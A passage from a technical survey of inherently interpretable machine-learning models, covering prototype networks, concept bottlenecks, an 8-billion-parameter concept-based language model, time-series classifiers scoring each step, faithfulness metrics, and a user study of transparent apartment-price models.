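| Correct photograph belongs to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

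Guessing would give 33.3%. The sparse layer's advantage also holds when the photograph the model scores highest for the class doesn't belong to it, so workers did more than identify the class and pick an example of it.

The result is for a robust network, one trained to withstand small malicious changes to its images. Wong and colleagues used it because synthetic images for an ordinary network's features are often hard to make sense of. The workers saw five features from each layer. That was about an eighth of what the sparse layer used per class, 39 features on average, but a much smaller share of what the dense layer used, which put the dense layer at a disadvantage. The task was also easier than predicting which of 1,000 classes the model would choose, because one photograph came from the top 0.01% for the class and the other two from clearly lower ranges.

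For over 30% of the sparse model's mistakes, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. Workers saw some of these misclassified photographs with the top feature for the wrong class and the top feature for the right class, again without names. They found the feature for the wrong class in 70.7% of the photographs, but found a random feature shown in its place in only 16.6%. So the synthetic images usually correspond to something people can see in the photograph, at least when one feature caused the mistake.

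### Scores from similarity to training patches

Prototype networks explain their features with real photographs. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2019, identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. Its convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of vectors, one for each region. The model also stores a number of vectors for each class, called prototypes. The similarity between a region and a prototype depends on the distance d between their vectors:

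similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ε is a tiny positive number. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 at a distance of 0, 2.4 at a distance of 0.1, and 0.7 at a distance of 1.

For each prototype, the network keeps the highest similarity in the photograph. A linear layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds the results to get a score. For example, a similarity of 4 to a head prototype with a weight of 1 adds 4 to the score, and a similarity of 2 to a wing prototype with a weight of 0.5 adds 1.

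A prototype learned in training is just a list of numbers, so ProtoPNet uses a step called projection to replace each prototype with the closest vector from the training photographs of the same class. The model can then display the patch the vector came from and present its reasoning as "this part of the bird looks like that part of a known bird".

The vectors in the grid have the same weakness as hidden states. The explanation marks one square of the photograph, but deep convolutional layers compute that square's vector from a much larger area. As a result, splitting the score exactly among the prototypes does not split it exactly among the parts of the image.

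Two later designs compute the similarities differently. ProtoViT uses a transformer instead of convolutional layers, and each of its prototypes consists of up to four small patches. It adds up the cosine similarities of the matching patches, so the total lies between −4 and 4, and it keeps the projection step. PIP-Net has no projection step. It scores how strongly each prototype is present in the image from 0 to 1, and its linear layer allows no negative weights. To make the prototypes meaningful, the network is trained to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same image.

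### Similar to the network but not to people

The explanation "this looks like that" works only if the network's similarity scores match what looks alike to the reader. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), using ProtoPNets trained to recognise 200 bird species.

They first added noise, too faint for people to notice, to photographs that the network classified correctly. In one photograph, the network had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head. With the noise added, it matched the prototype even more strongly to the stomach, but still named the right species. They then tried to move the match for each of the five most active prototypes in 200 photographs. With ResNet-18 as the underlying network, they succeeded for at least one prototype in 99.5% of the photographs, and with ResNet-34 in 93%. As with the attacks on self-explaining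 networks, these rates don't apply to ordinary photographs.

In their other experiment, which used no malicious noise, they saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. People can hardly see the difference. The table shows accuracy on test photographs with the same compression and on the uncompressed originals.

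| Underlying network | Same compression as in training | No compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The networks had learned to identify species by traces of compression. ResNet-18 remained about 80% accurate on the species it had always seen uncompressed, but was right only about 9% of the time on the others. Yet the explanations showed patches of birds and gave no sign that compression mattered. A hospital could have the same problem if most of its images of one disease came from one scanner, and a doctor would find the mistake much harder to notice than a birdwatcher would.

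### Birds identified by car parts

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) went further and replaced all the prototypes in trained ProtoViT models with patches from photographs of cars. The models still had to identify 200 bird species. For comparison, the table includes prototypes from 13 bird species that aren't in the dataset.

| Underlying network | Original bird prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
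|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The two larger networks identified birds with about 85% accuracy by their similarity to cars. One model matched a bird's eye to a headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Another match was between a blue bird and blue car parts.

A linear layer that receives similarities to 2,000 different patches can tell species apart even if the patches have nothing to do with birds, just as distances to enough landmarks determine where a town is even if none of the landmarks are towns. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the prototypes are meaningful. A control with random vectors as prototypes would show whether the car patches contributed anything beyond serving as reference points.

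Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". Their experiment doesn't quite establish this for models that keep their original prototypes, which come from the correct species and give somewhat better accuracy. But it does undermine the usual evidence for these models, a set of examples where the matching patches look convincing, because people who look for a resemblance tend to find one. Even with the car prototypes, a reader can justify many of the matches, for example by noting that a wing and a car door are both black.

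### Explanations that hide why a prediction changed

For PIP-Net, Baniecki and Biecek used medical images, where a hidden fault could do more harm. They manipulated models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant so that a small pattern in a corner of the image would change the prediction. In some cases the explanation stayed almost the same and didn't mark the pattern, while in others it showed new, misleading evidence for the changed diagnosis. They did the same with models that detect abnormalities in bone X-rays.

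The pattern changed about 85% of predictions on average. For the most vulnerable network on skin lesions, it changed 91% when the aim was to keep the explanation the same and 97% when the aim was to mislead, while accuracy on normal images stayed within 0.1 points of the original. These rates don't measure how often the explanation concealed the cause of the change. Baniecki and Biecek demonstrate the concealment with selected images and a measure of how much the internal representation shifts. They also show failures, where the explanation marked the pattern or the prediction didn't change.

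PIP-Net's linear layer still works exactly as described in these cases. When the diagnosis changes, the prototype scores change too, and their weighted sum accounts for the whole change. But the explanation links the prototype score to the wrong part of the image. It marks a plausible part of the lesion, although the score changed because of something in the corner.

PIP-Net is also meant to abstain when an image contains none of its prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this. Their medical models accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar input and never abstained.

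### Repairs and their limits

One defence is that the manipulations require privileged access. An attacker must edit the trained model to replace the prototypes, or interfere with training to hide a pattern's influence. A hospital that trains its own models and controls its data is less exposed than one that downloads them. PIP-Net also stores no projected prototypes that an attacker could replace. But the defence based on privileged access doesn't apply to the JPEG experiment, because an honest developer could have trained the same faulty model by accident.

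Better training helps to some extent. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets to resist malicious noise, which reduced the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 34% for ResNet-18 and from 93% to 27% for ResNet-34. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34. The remedy for compression reduced accuracy much less. When they compressed training photographs at random, regardless of species, ResNet-18 scored 74.7% on compressed test photographs and 76.3% on originals. Similarities still changed somewhat with compression, but far less erratically. This remedy works only if the developer already suspects that compression is a problem.

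Pach and colleagues proposed in 2025 to align prototypes with parts of the object and to separate colour from other visual features, which would address matches such as the blue bird and the blue car. ProtoPDebug, by Bontempelli and colleagues, lets people correct a model's prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek suggest it as a possible defence against manipulation, but it works only if people notice the fault. A global inspection of the prototypes in Baniecki and Biecek's PIP-Net models could not reveal the hidden pattern, because none of the images illustrating them contained it.

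### Named concepts and leakage

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use named concepts instead of patches. One part of the network predicts concepts that people have labelled in the training data, such as "blue wings", and a linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores alone. A user who sees that the model has missed the blue wings can correct that score and get a new prediction. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, this strict design often reduces accuracy because the concepts may leave out information the task requires.

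The network can sometimes get around the restriction by putting extra information into the concept scores, a problem known as leakage. Suppose species A and B both have blue wings, and "blue wings" is the only concept. A correct score of 1 for every bird would make the species impossible to tell apart. But if the network learns to output 0.90 for A and 0.99 for B, the last layer can use

score for B = 100·(blue wings) − 94.5

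which is −4.5 for A and 4.5 for B. The model is now always right about the species and, with the usual threshold of 0.5, always right about the wings. If a user corrects an A bird's score from 0.90 to 1, however, the score for B becomes 5.5 and the model changes its answer to the wrong species.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept called "sports" that also contains information about gender. The concept's contribution correctly gives the effect of removing it from the calculation, so the explanation is faithful in that sense, but the name is incomplete. Hoffmann and colleagues' JPEG experiment measured a similar fault in prototype networks. The similarity scores were shown with pictures of birds but also contained information about compression, and accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points without the compression.

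One remedy is to train the last layer on the correct concept labels instead of the predicted scores, as Koh and colleagues did in one version. In the example, both species would then have a score of 1, so the last layer could not learn to separate them. Researchers can also check for leakage by replacing the predicted scores with the correct labels in a finished model and measuring how much accuracy falls.

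Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters, but they did not attack any. They argue that nobody can swap in car patches because the model has no projection step, and that labelled concepts would make a hidden pattern easier to discover. The first argument is sound for models with human labels. The second is weaker if concepts leak, because a pattern in the corner of the image could change the score for "irregular border" even if the lesion's border stayed the same. They note that nobody had yet studied such attacks on concept bottleneck models, and they expect attackers to have more opportunities when a model generates its concepts automatically.

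### A language model with named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built a much larger model of this kind at the company Guide Labs. Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters and a library of over 33,000 named concepts, such as topics and tones of voice. Before the last layer, it splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known part is a sum of learned vectors, one per named concept, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The unknown part is the same kind of sum over unnamed concepts, and the residual is whatever remains. Because the last layer is linear, the logit of every possible next word splits exactly into contributions from these three parts.

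The parts add up to the logit exactly because of how the residual is defined, and they would do so however badly the model recognised concepts. If a logit is 2, the parts could be 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3, or they could be −7, 4 and 5. If someone changed a concept's activity and the model recomputed the residual, the residual would offset the change and the logit would stay at 2. To make the concepts matter, Madsen and colleagues randomly drop the residual during training, so the model sometimes has to predict words without it. They also train the unknown part to leave as little as possible to the residual, and at first they often replace the predicted concepts with the labelled ones to limit leakage.

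They report four measures of how well this works.

| Measure | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|
| Share of the logit from known and unknown concepts | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes | 3.77 out of 5 |
| Error in recognising known concepts | 0.002 |
| Statistical dependence between the known and unknown parts | 1.55 |

The share of 0.876 includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't mean that a reader can put 88% of a prediction into words. It is also calculated from the absolute sizes of the three parts. If the two concept parts are 5 and −4 and the residual is 1, the logit is 2 and half of it comes from the residual, but the concepts' share is 90%.

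The score of 3.77 comes from another language model, which compared each concept's name and description with the words that the concept makes more likely. This is useful evidence about the names because training doesn't directly reward such a match. But the score only measures how well the names fit a concept's effect on the output, not how well they fit the texts that activate it.

The low recognition error is harder to interpret, because almost all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any given passage. If ten were present on average, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have an error of about 0.003. The labels also apply to whole passages, and the model satisfies them if a concept is active at any one of the hidden words it predicts, so they don't indicate where in the passage the concept occurs.

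The design seems to reduce capability only slightly. The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller versions, all four measures improved with more computing power, although the 8-billion-parameter model fell slightly short of the trend in the first two.

Under Madsen and colleagues' definition, an interpretable model's explanations must predict the effect of a change. None of the four measures tests this. Removing one concept's term from the last layer, with everything else fixed, changes each logit by exactly that term's contribution, so the prediction is always right. A harder test would remove the sentences about tourism from a prompt, rerun the whole model, and compare the change in each logit with the tourism concept's original contribution.

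## Time-series classifiers that score every time step

NeuroView-RNN has separate classifier weights for every time step. Several newer time-series classifiers apply one small classifier to all the steps and then combine its scores, which requires far fewer weights and lets a pattern contribute to the prediction wherever it occurs. Their designers have also tested the explanations more thoroughly, using random controls and synthetic series in which they know where the evidence is. The tests often give conflicting results, and each can fail for different reasons.

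### MILLET and conjunctive pooling

*Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) treats a series as a bag of time steps. In multiple instance learning, only the bag has a label. For example, a heart recording may be labelled "abnormal" although nobody has marked the abnormal beat. The paper's framework, MILLET, computes a score for each class at every time step and is trained using only the label of the whole series.

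An ordinary convolutional network first turns each step t and its surroundings into a list of 128 numbers, z(t), to which MILLET adds a code for the step's position. From z(t), one small network computes an attention value a(t) between 0 and 1, and a linear classifier computes a score s(t) for each class. Conjunctive pooling, the version that Early and colleagues recommend, multiplies the two and averages over all T steps:

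logits = (a(1)·s(1) + a(2)·s(2) + … + a(T)·s(T)) / T

Here is an example with three steps and one class.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Class score | 2 | −3 | 6 | |
| Contribution | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Step 3 has the highest class score, but its attention is so low that it contributes less than step 1. Unlike in RETAIN, the attention values don't have to add up to 1, so raising one doesn't automatically lower the others.

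Early and colleagues also tried three simpler kinds of pooling. Instance pooling leaves out the attention and averages the class scores. Additive pooling multiplies z(t) by the attention before classifying it. Attention pooling averages the weighted z(t), classifies the average, and provides only the attention values as an explanation.

Some of these differences disappear because the classifier is linear. Classifying the average of the steps gives the same result as classifying each step and averaging the outputs, so instance pooling computes the same logit as the ordinary average pooling it replaces, apart from the position code and some training details. The formulas for attention pooling and additive pooling also give the same logit, and only the methods' explanations differ.

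### Accuracy and explanation scores

Conjunctive pooling, which scores every time step, raised accuracy on 85 UCR datasets from 84.1% to 84.6%, averaged over three convolutional networks. With InceptionTime, the best of the three, it reached 85.6%, compared with 85.3% for average pooling. Two leading methods of other kinds scored 85.7% and 86.0%.

To test the explanations, Early and colleagues created WebTraffic, a synthetic dataset that imitates a week of visits to a website in 1,008 ten-minute steps. Nine of the ten classes have a planted change, such as random spikes or a stretch of almost no traffic, and the tenth has none.

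The first, AOPCR, is a deletion test. It removes the highest-ranked 5% of steps, then the next 5%, and so on until half the series is gone. It averages the falls in the class's logit and subtracts the average fall from removing steps in random order. It deletes the steps instead of replacing them, so steps that used to be far apart end up next to each other.

The second measure, NDCG@n, compares the ranking with the planted change. If the change covers n steps, only the first n places in the ranking count. A planted step in place j adds 1/log2(j + 1) to the total, and the score is this total divided by the total for a perfect ranking. With two planted steps, a ranking that has only one of them in its first two places scores 0.61 if that step is first and 0.39 if it is second.

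These are the results on WebTraffic with InceptionTime, the most accurate network.

| Explanation | AOPCR | NDCG@n |
|---|---|---|
| CAM, on average pooling | 12.5 | 0.707 |
| MILLET, instance pooling | 13.2 | 0.704 |
| MILLET, conjunctive pooling | 11.1 | 0.694 |
| MILLET, additive pooling | 10.3 | 0.684 |
| MILLET, attention pooling | −1.6 | 0.420 |
| SHAP, best result | −4.0 | 0.259 |

CAM, or class activation mapping, multiplies each z(t) by the classifier's weights for a class. Early and colleagues present it as a post hoc method, but for a network with average pooling it splits the logit across time steps as exactly as MILLET does, so the similar scores are unsurprising. On this network, CAM beats conjunctive pooling on both measures. But averaged over the three networks, CAM has an AOPCR of 15.4, compared with 16.4 for instance pooling and 16.6 for additive pooling. The paper's main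 comparison gives MILLET 17.5 because it uses the best kind of pooling for each network. On the UCR datasets, conjunctive pooling and CAM score nearly the same, at 5.76 and 5.71.

The low scores for attention pooling support the earlier criticism of attention weights. Attention pooling and additive pooling have formulas that give the same logit, but the attention values alone rank the time steps much worse than the contributions do. However, the trained networks differed. With the simplest network, attention pooling was 78.1% accurate on the UCR datasets and additive pooling was 83.5% accurate, a gap that the formulas don't explain.

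SHAP did badly partly because it used only 500 samples to estimate the importance of 1,008 time steps. It still took over 800 times as long as MILLET in a timing test on another dataset.

Early and colleagues also used the explanations to discover that their models favoured the beginning and end of each series. They traced this fault to the zeros that the convolutional layers add at the edges. Repeating the first and last values instead reduced the problem.

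### SEA-Net, a model a tenth of the size

MILLET with InceptionTime has 423,707 parameters, but only 1,041 of them are in the parts that distinguish it from average pooling. *SEA-Net* (Rehman and Mondal, 2026) therefore keeps the step-by-step scoring and shrinks the convolutional network. Its main model has 41,324 parameters, so it might fit on a microcontroller.

Each unit of the new network first applies filters of 5, 11 and 23 steps to every channel separately. It then mixes the 64 channels at each time step, reducing them to 16 numbers and expanding them again to save parameters. Each block contains two units, and the spacing between the steps a filter covers doubles from one block to the next. No layer shortens the series, so every time step keeps its own features.

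Those features can still depend on inputs 330 steps away in either direction, about a third of the length of a WebTraffic series, even with four blocks. The paper describes six, but the number of parameters saved by squeezing is consistent with four. As with hidden states, a step's score therefore doesn't reflect that step's input alone.

The main model also changes the pooling by computing a separate attention value for each class and averaging only the steps with the most evidence for that class. If five of 100 steps have evidence of 10 and the rest have zero, the average over all steps is 0.5, while the average over the top ten is 5. A short signal can therefore produce a high average even in a long series.

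But this makes it harder to predict from the contributions how the score will change if a step is removed. If three steps have evidence of 3, 2 and 1 and the model averages the top two, the score is 2.5. Removing the first step brings in the third, and the score falls to 1.5. The fall is 1.0, although the first step's contribution was 1.5. The map also shows evidence at steps the model didn't select, which isn't part of the score.

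| | SEA-Net | MILLET, same training | MILLET, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, WebTraffic | 93.1% | 88.8% | 91.8% |
| NDCG@n, WebTraffic | 0.765 | 0.681 | 0.643 |
| AOPCR, WebTraffic | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy, 85 UCR datasets | 81.0% | 82.7% | 84.5% (published) |

SEA-Net agrees better with the planted changes than MILLET does, partly, it seems, because of its new pooling. When Rehman and Mondal varied only the share of time steps the model keeps, NDCG@n rose from 0.722 with all of them to 0.755 with 10%, though they ran each setting once. They also used WebTraffic, the dataset with the planted changes, while designing the model. On the UCR datasets, SEA-Net is less accurate than MILLET, and it took a wider version with about 270,000 parameters to close the gap with the MILLET model trained in the same way. They have not yet run any version on a microcontroller, and SEA-Net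 needs more working memory than MILLET despite having fewer parameters.

### Raising a faithfulness score by training longer

The two MILLET columns in the table come from the same architecture, data and code, but one used nearly four times the training budget. With the longer training, AOPCR rose from 2.5 to 12.1, while NDCG@n fell. Someone who used AOPCR to measure faithfulness would conclude that the explanations had become almost five times better.

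Rehman and Mondal explain this by the scale of the logits. Even after a model classifies the training series correctly, it can reduce its loss by making the logits larger, because this raises the probability of the correct class. Larger logits can fall further when steps are removed. Subtracting the result of removing steps in random order doesn't help, because that result grows too.

Suppose there are two classes, and the logit of one stays at zero. Multiplying every logit by five changes neither the predicted class nor the ranking of the time steps.

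| | Original logits | Logits multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, full series | 4 | 20 |
| Logit without the top-ranked steps | 1 | 5 |
| Logit without random steps | 3 | 15 |
| Extra fall in the logit compared with random removal | 2 | 10 |
| Extra fall in the probability compared with random removal | 22 points | 0.7 points |

The deletion score based on logits is five times higher for the second model. Using probabilities instead has the opposite problem, because the second model is so confident that its probability hardly changes. In this example, dividing the fall in the logit by the difference between the two classes' logits on the full series would give both models the same score.

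The UCR results also suggest that longer training makes MILLET overconfident. MILLET was more accurate in the published results, which used longer training, than in Rehman and Mondal's shorter runs, but its average loss on the test series was also higher (1.23 versus 0.53). A more accurate model can still have a higher loss if it is very confident when it is wrong.

Rehman and Mondal conclude that AOPCR is comparable only between models with the same training budget. It may not be comparable even then. Of all the models they trained on the same budget, the simplest convolutional network had the highest AOPCR, 3.8, and the lowest NDCG@n, 0.533. This also casts doubt on the trade-off that Early and colleagues report, in which more complex networks are more accurate but less interpretable, because they measured interpretability with AOPCR on the UCR datasets. On WebTraffic, the most complex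 network had the highest NDCG@n.

The fall in NDCG@n doesn't prove that longer training made the explanations less faithful. A model may learn to rely on a small part of the planted change, and a faithful explanation would then leave out the rest. Early and colleagues saw something similar in the stretches of almost no traffic, where MILLET mainly marked the beginning and the end.

### Deletion scores that favour one class

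A deletion score can also differ between classes within one model. Baer, Grau and colleagues had found such differences on existing datasets, and in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) they built synthetic datasets to see what causes them. Each series has 150 steps of noise with one pattern at a random position: a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. Both classes have the same pattern, but in class 1 it is either twice as high or twice as long.

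They trained two kinds of convolutional network and explained the predictions with three post hoc methods. To compute a deletion score, they replaced time steps with zeros or noise, once starting with the highest-ranked steps and once with the lowest-ranked. The score is how much lower the class's probability was when the highest-ranked steps were replaced first. They also scored how well each explanation matched the position of the pattern, with 0 for random rankings and 1 for perfect ones.

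Occlusion replaces parts of the input and records the change in the output. For sine waves of different heights, its explanations matched the pattern better for class 1 on seven of the eight datasets, but the deletion score, calculated by replacing values with zeros, was higher for class 0 on six. For individual series, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

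| | Class 0 (lower wave) | Class 1 (higher wave) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, match with the planted wave | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, deletion score | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| InceptionTime, match with the planted wave | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| InceptionTime, deletion score | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Baer and colleagues show that a difference in height or length is enough to produce the effect, but they don't establish why. Part of the effect is a real difference in the explanations, since how well they match the planted pattern also varies by class. Another part may come from how the model classifies a series without a pattern. Neither class contains such series, but the two probabilities must still add up to 1. If the model assigns series without a pattern to class 1, deleting the pattern from a class 1 series barely lowers the probability of class 1, however good the explanation is. This would also explain why the two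 networks differ, and one could test it by giving them pure noise.

For level shifts, Baer and colleagues suspect that the explanations mark the edges of the raised section, where the series changes, while their measure counts the whole section as the correct answer. If so, a low match would reflect a flaw in the measure.

Averaging over classes hides all of this, and results from a single class, like those from Barberan and colleagues' test on InsectWingbeat, may not hold for the other classes.

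### Retraining on the highest-ranked steps

Deletion tests also produce series unlike the training data. One remedy is to train a new model on the altered series. In *AnchorMoE*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a version called I(20), which masks all but the 20% of steps that an explanation ranks highest and measures the accuracy of a classifier retrained on what remains.

AnchorMoE works on series with several channels, such as the readings of several sensors. It cuts a series into short patches and sends each patch to a few of its specialised subnetworks, called "experts". The score for a class is an exact sum of one contribution per patch. Each contribution includes a weight for how reliable the patch seems. These weights add up to 1 across the series, so changing one patch can change the contributions of all the others, as in RETAIN.

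AnchorMoE had the best average rank for accuracy among ten classifiers on 18 public datasets. Xie and colleagues tested its explanations on seven of these datasets. The table shows I(20) on four of them for AnchorMoE, plain gradients and FIT, which was the strongest post hoc method overall.

| Dataset | Random steps | Gradient | FIT | AnchorMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterTrajectories | 77.1% | 81.9% | 93.9% | 93.8% |
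| Heartbeat | 69.3% | 64.9% | 77.7% | 72.9% |
| NATOPS | 62.4% | 56.3% | 84.4% | 83.7% |
| Cricket | 71.3% | 68.1% | 88.0% | 94.0% |

Choosing steps at random beats choosing them by gradient on three of these datasets. Neighbouring steps often contain similar information, so a random fifth of the steps can preserve the overall shape of a series, while a ranking that puts its top steps close together may keep only one part of it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that I(20) alone cannot establish faithfulness. They also report a deletion test, on which AnchorMoE scored best on all seven datasets.

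Retraining also changes what is measured, because the new classifier can use different steps from the original model. If two channels are identical and the original model uses only the first, an explanation that marks the second would score just as well on I(20), even though it is wrong about the model.

An explanation can even pass the test without marking any useful steps. Suppose a method always marks the first fifth of a series if the model predicts class A, and the last fifth if it predicts class B. The retrained classifier can tell the classes apart by which end is masked, even if both ends contain only noise. Training a classifier on only the positions of the masked steps would show how much of the accuracy comes from the mask's position.

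### Agreement with planted evidence

Xie and colleagues also built four synthetic datasets, each with three classes, 128 steps and four channels. Patterns of 16 steps determine the class. Localized-Context has one such pattern, and Composition-Context has two, one in each half of the series. The other two datasets have two class patterns plus one or three conspicuous distractors unrelated to the class.

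The evaluation used the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of marked steps that belong to the planted patterns, and recall is the share of planted steps that are marked. A perfect ranking of the steps scores 1.

| Dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | FIT | AnchorMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localized-Context | 0.199 | 0.256 | 0.353 | 0.584 |
| Composition-Context | 0.389 | 0.458 | 0.510 | 0.643 |
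| Distractor | 0.392 | 0.734 | 0.578 | 0.799 |
| Multi-Distractor | 0.396 | 0.657 | 0.589 | 0.746 |

AnchorMoE beats every post hoc method on all four datasets. Its lead is smaller with distractors than on the two context datasets, where the correct answer is less clear. Those two also have a weak class-dependent shift in their last channel, which Xie and colleagues deliberately left unmarked. A model could use the shift to classify the series, and an explanation that correctly reported this would score lower. Removing the shift from the test series and measuring the fall in accuracy would show whether the models used it.

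AnchorMoE's advantage is larger than an older test of post hoc methods might suggest. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail and colleagues built 70 synthetic datasets, most with 50 channels and 50 steps. They raised the values in certain channels and steps for one class and lowered them for the other. They trained recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers, and applied about ten post hoc methods to the models with over 95% accuracy.

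They took more care with deletion than most later studies, replacing the removed values with new ones from the process that had generated the background, so the altered series still resembled real ones. Even so, in most cases the methods that produced the steepest falls in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall in finding the planted values. The type of network mattered more than the explanation method. For the LSTM, removing the highest-ranked values had about the same effect as removing random ones.

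The methods failed to pick out the right channels because they marked almost every channel at an important time step. Ismail and colleagues got better results by scoring time steps and channels separately. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling, masks one whole time step at a time and measures how much the explanation changes. For the important steps, it then does the same with each channel and multiplies the two scores. With a convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another.

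Post hoc methods failed this test on series with several channels, and none of the three newer designs has passed that part. The MILLET and SEA-Net experiments use single-channel series, and Ismail and colleagues found that post hoc maps were also readable when they rearranged their data into one channel. AnchorMoE handles several channels, but each of its patches includes all of them, so a contribution shows when the evidence occurred and not which sensor recorded it.

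## Whether people do better with a transparent model

Deletion tests and planted signals compare an explanation with a model or a dataset, but they don't measure whether it helps people. To find that out, researchers have to give people a task, show the model's workings to only some of them, and compare how the two groups do. The results so far are less favourable than one might expect, even for models far simpler than a recurrent network.

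### Apartment prices from a visible or hidden formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments of this kind with 3,800 participants, and published the final version in 2021. They used linear regression, which should be about as easy to understand as a model can be. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They saw eight features of each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. The simpler of two models used only two of these features:

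price = $350,000 · bathrooms + $1,000 · square feet − $260,000

The other model kept these numbers and added weights for the remaining six features. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predictions. The researchers mostly chose apartments for which both models predicted the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

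The first experiment split 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk into five groups of about 250. One group had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, the groups with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The table shows the averages for the ten test apartments with ordinary layouts.

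| | Two features, visible | Eight features, visible | Two features, hidden | Eight features, hidden | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | – |
| Distance between own estimate and model's prediction | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | – |
| Error in own estimate | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |

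Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, and those who saw eight weights were the worst, behind even people who saw no weights. Even with two features, the average error was $132,000. Doing the sum would have put anyone within $50,000 of the rounded prediction, so many participants evidently didn't do it. The eight-feature model also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, because that number is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that this negative weight may have confused people, which is the problem that suppressor variables cause.

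Seeing the formula did not make people follow the model more closely when it was right. The planned comparison, between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model, found no significant difference. The two-feature model's average error on these ten apartments works out at about $178,000, so participants made its predictions worse by adjusting them. If anything, seeing the weights led people to adjust more. Across both models, people who saw the weights deviated from the predictions by about $12,000 more than people who didn't, a small but statistically significant difference.

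The last two apartments tested whether people notice a bad mistake. One was an invented apartment with a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, for which the two-feature formula gives

3 · $350,000 + 726 · $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The groups that saw the weights stayed closer to this price than the groups that didn't (p = 0.003), even though seeing that each bathroom added $350,000 gave them a good reason to distrust it. The other apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. For this apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they were from the model's prediction, but people who saw the weights made larger errors relative to the actual price, and people with no model made the smallest.

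Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people. The main results were the same.

### Why seeing the formula could hide a mistake

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants priced all the apartments before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This let the researchers measure how far people moved towards the model's advice. Someone who first says $800,000, sees $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway. People moved about as far with the visible two-feature model as with the hidden eight-feature one. But this time the groups that saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

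The researchers offer two explanations. People busy with a formula may overlook an odd layout that they would have noticed if they had priced the apartment first. People who can predict the model well have also already written down its inflated price, which may pull their own estimate upwards.

They tested the first part in a fourth experiment with 800 people, using only the two-feature model and dropping the step in which participants guessed its prediction. Half the participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices of two odd apartments than people who didn't (p < 0.001 for both). With the warning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

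This is good evidence that people who saw the formula failed to notice or act on the odd layout, but weaker evidence that they failed because they had too much information. Two weights and a constant are not much to read, and in the first experiment the number of features made no significant difference to how far people strayed from the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment. The warning also told participants to take the layout into account, which is a strong hint that the model had not. The warning might therefore have worked just as well if people had trusted the price because the formula seemed to justify it. Showing some participants just as many numbers, but ones unrelated to the model, would help separate the two explanations.

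The researchers point out that they studied only laypeople, using one kind of model in one subject area. The participants also had little at stake, since they earned between $1 and $2.50 regardless of their answers.

### Blackjack players and dermatologists with named concepts

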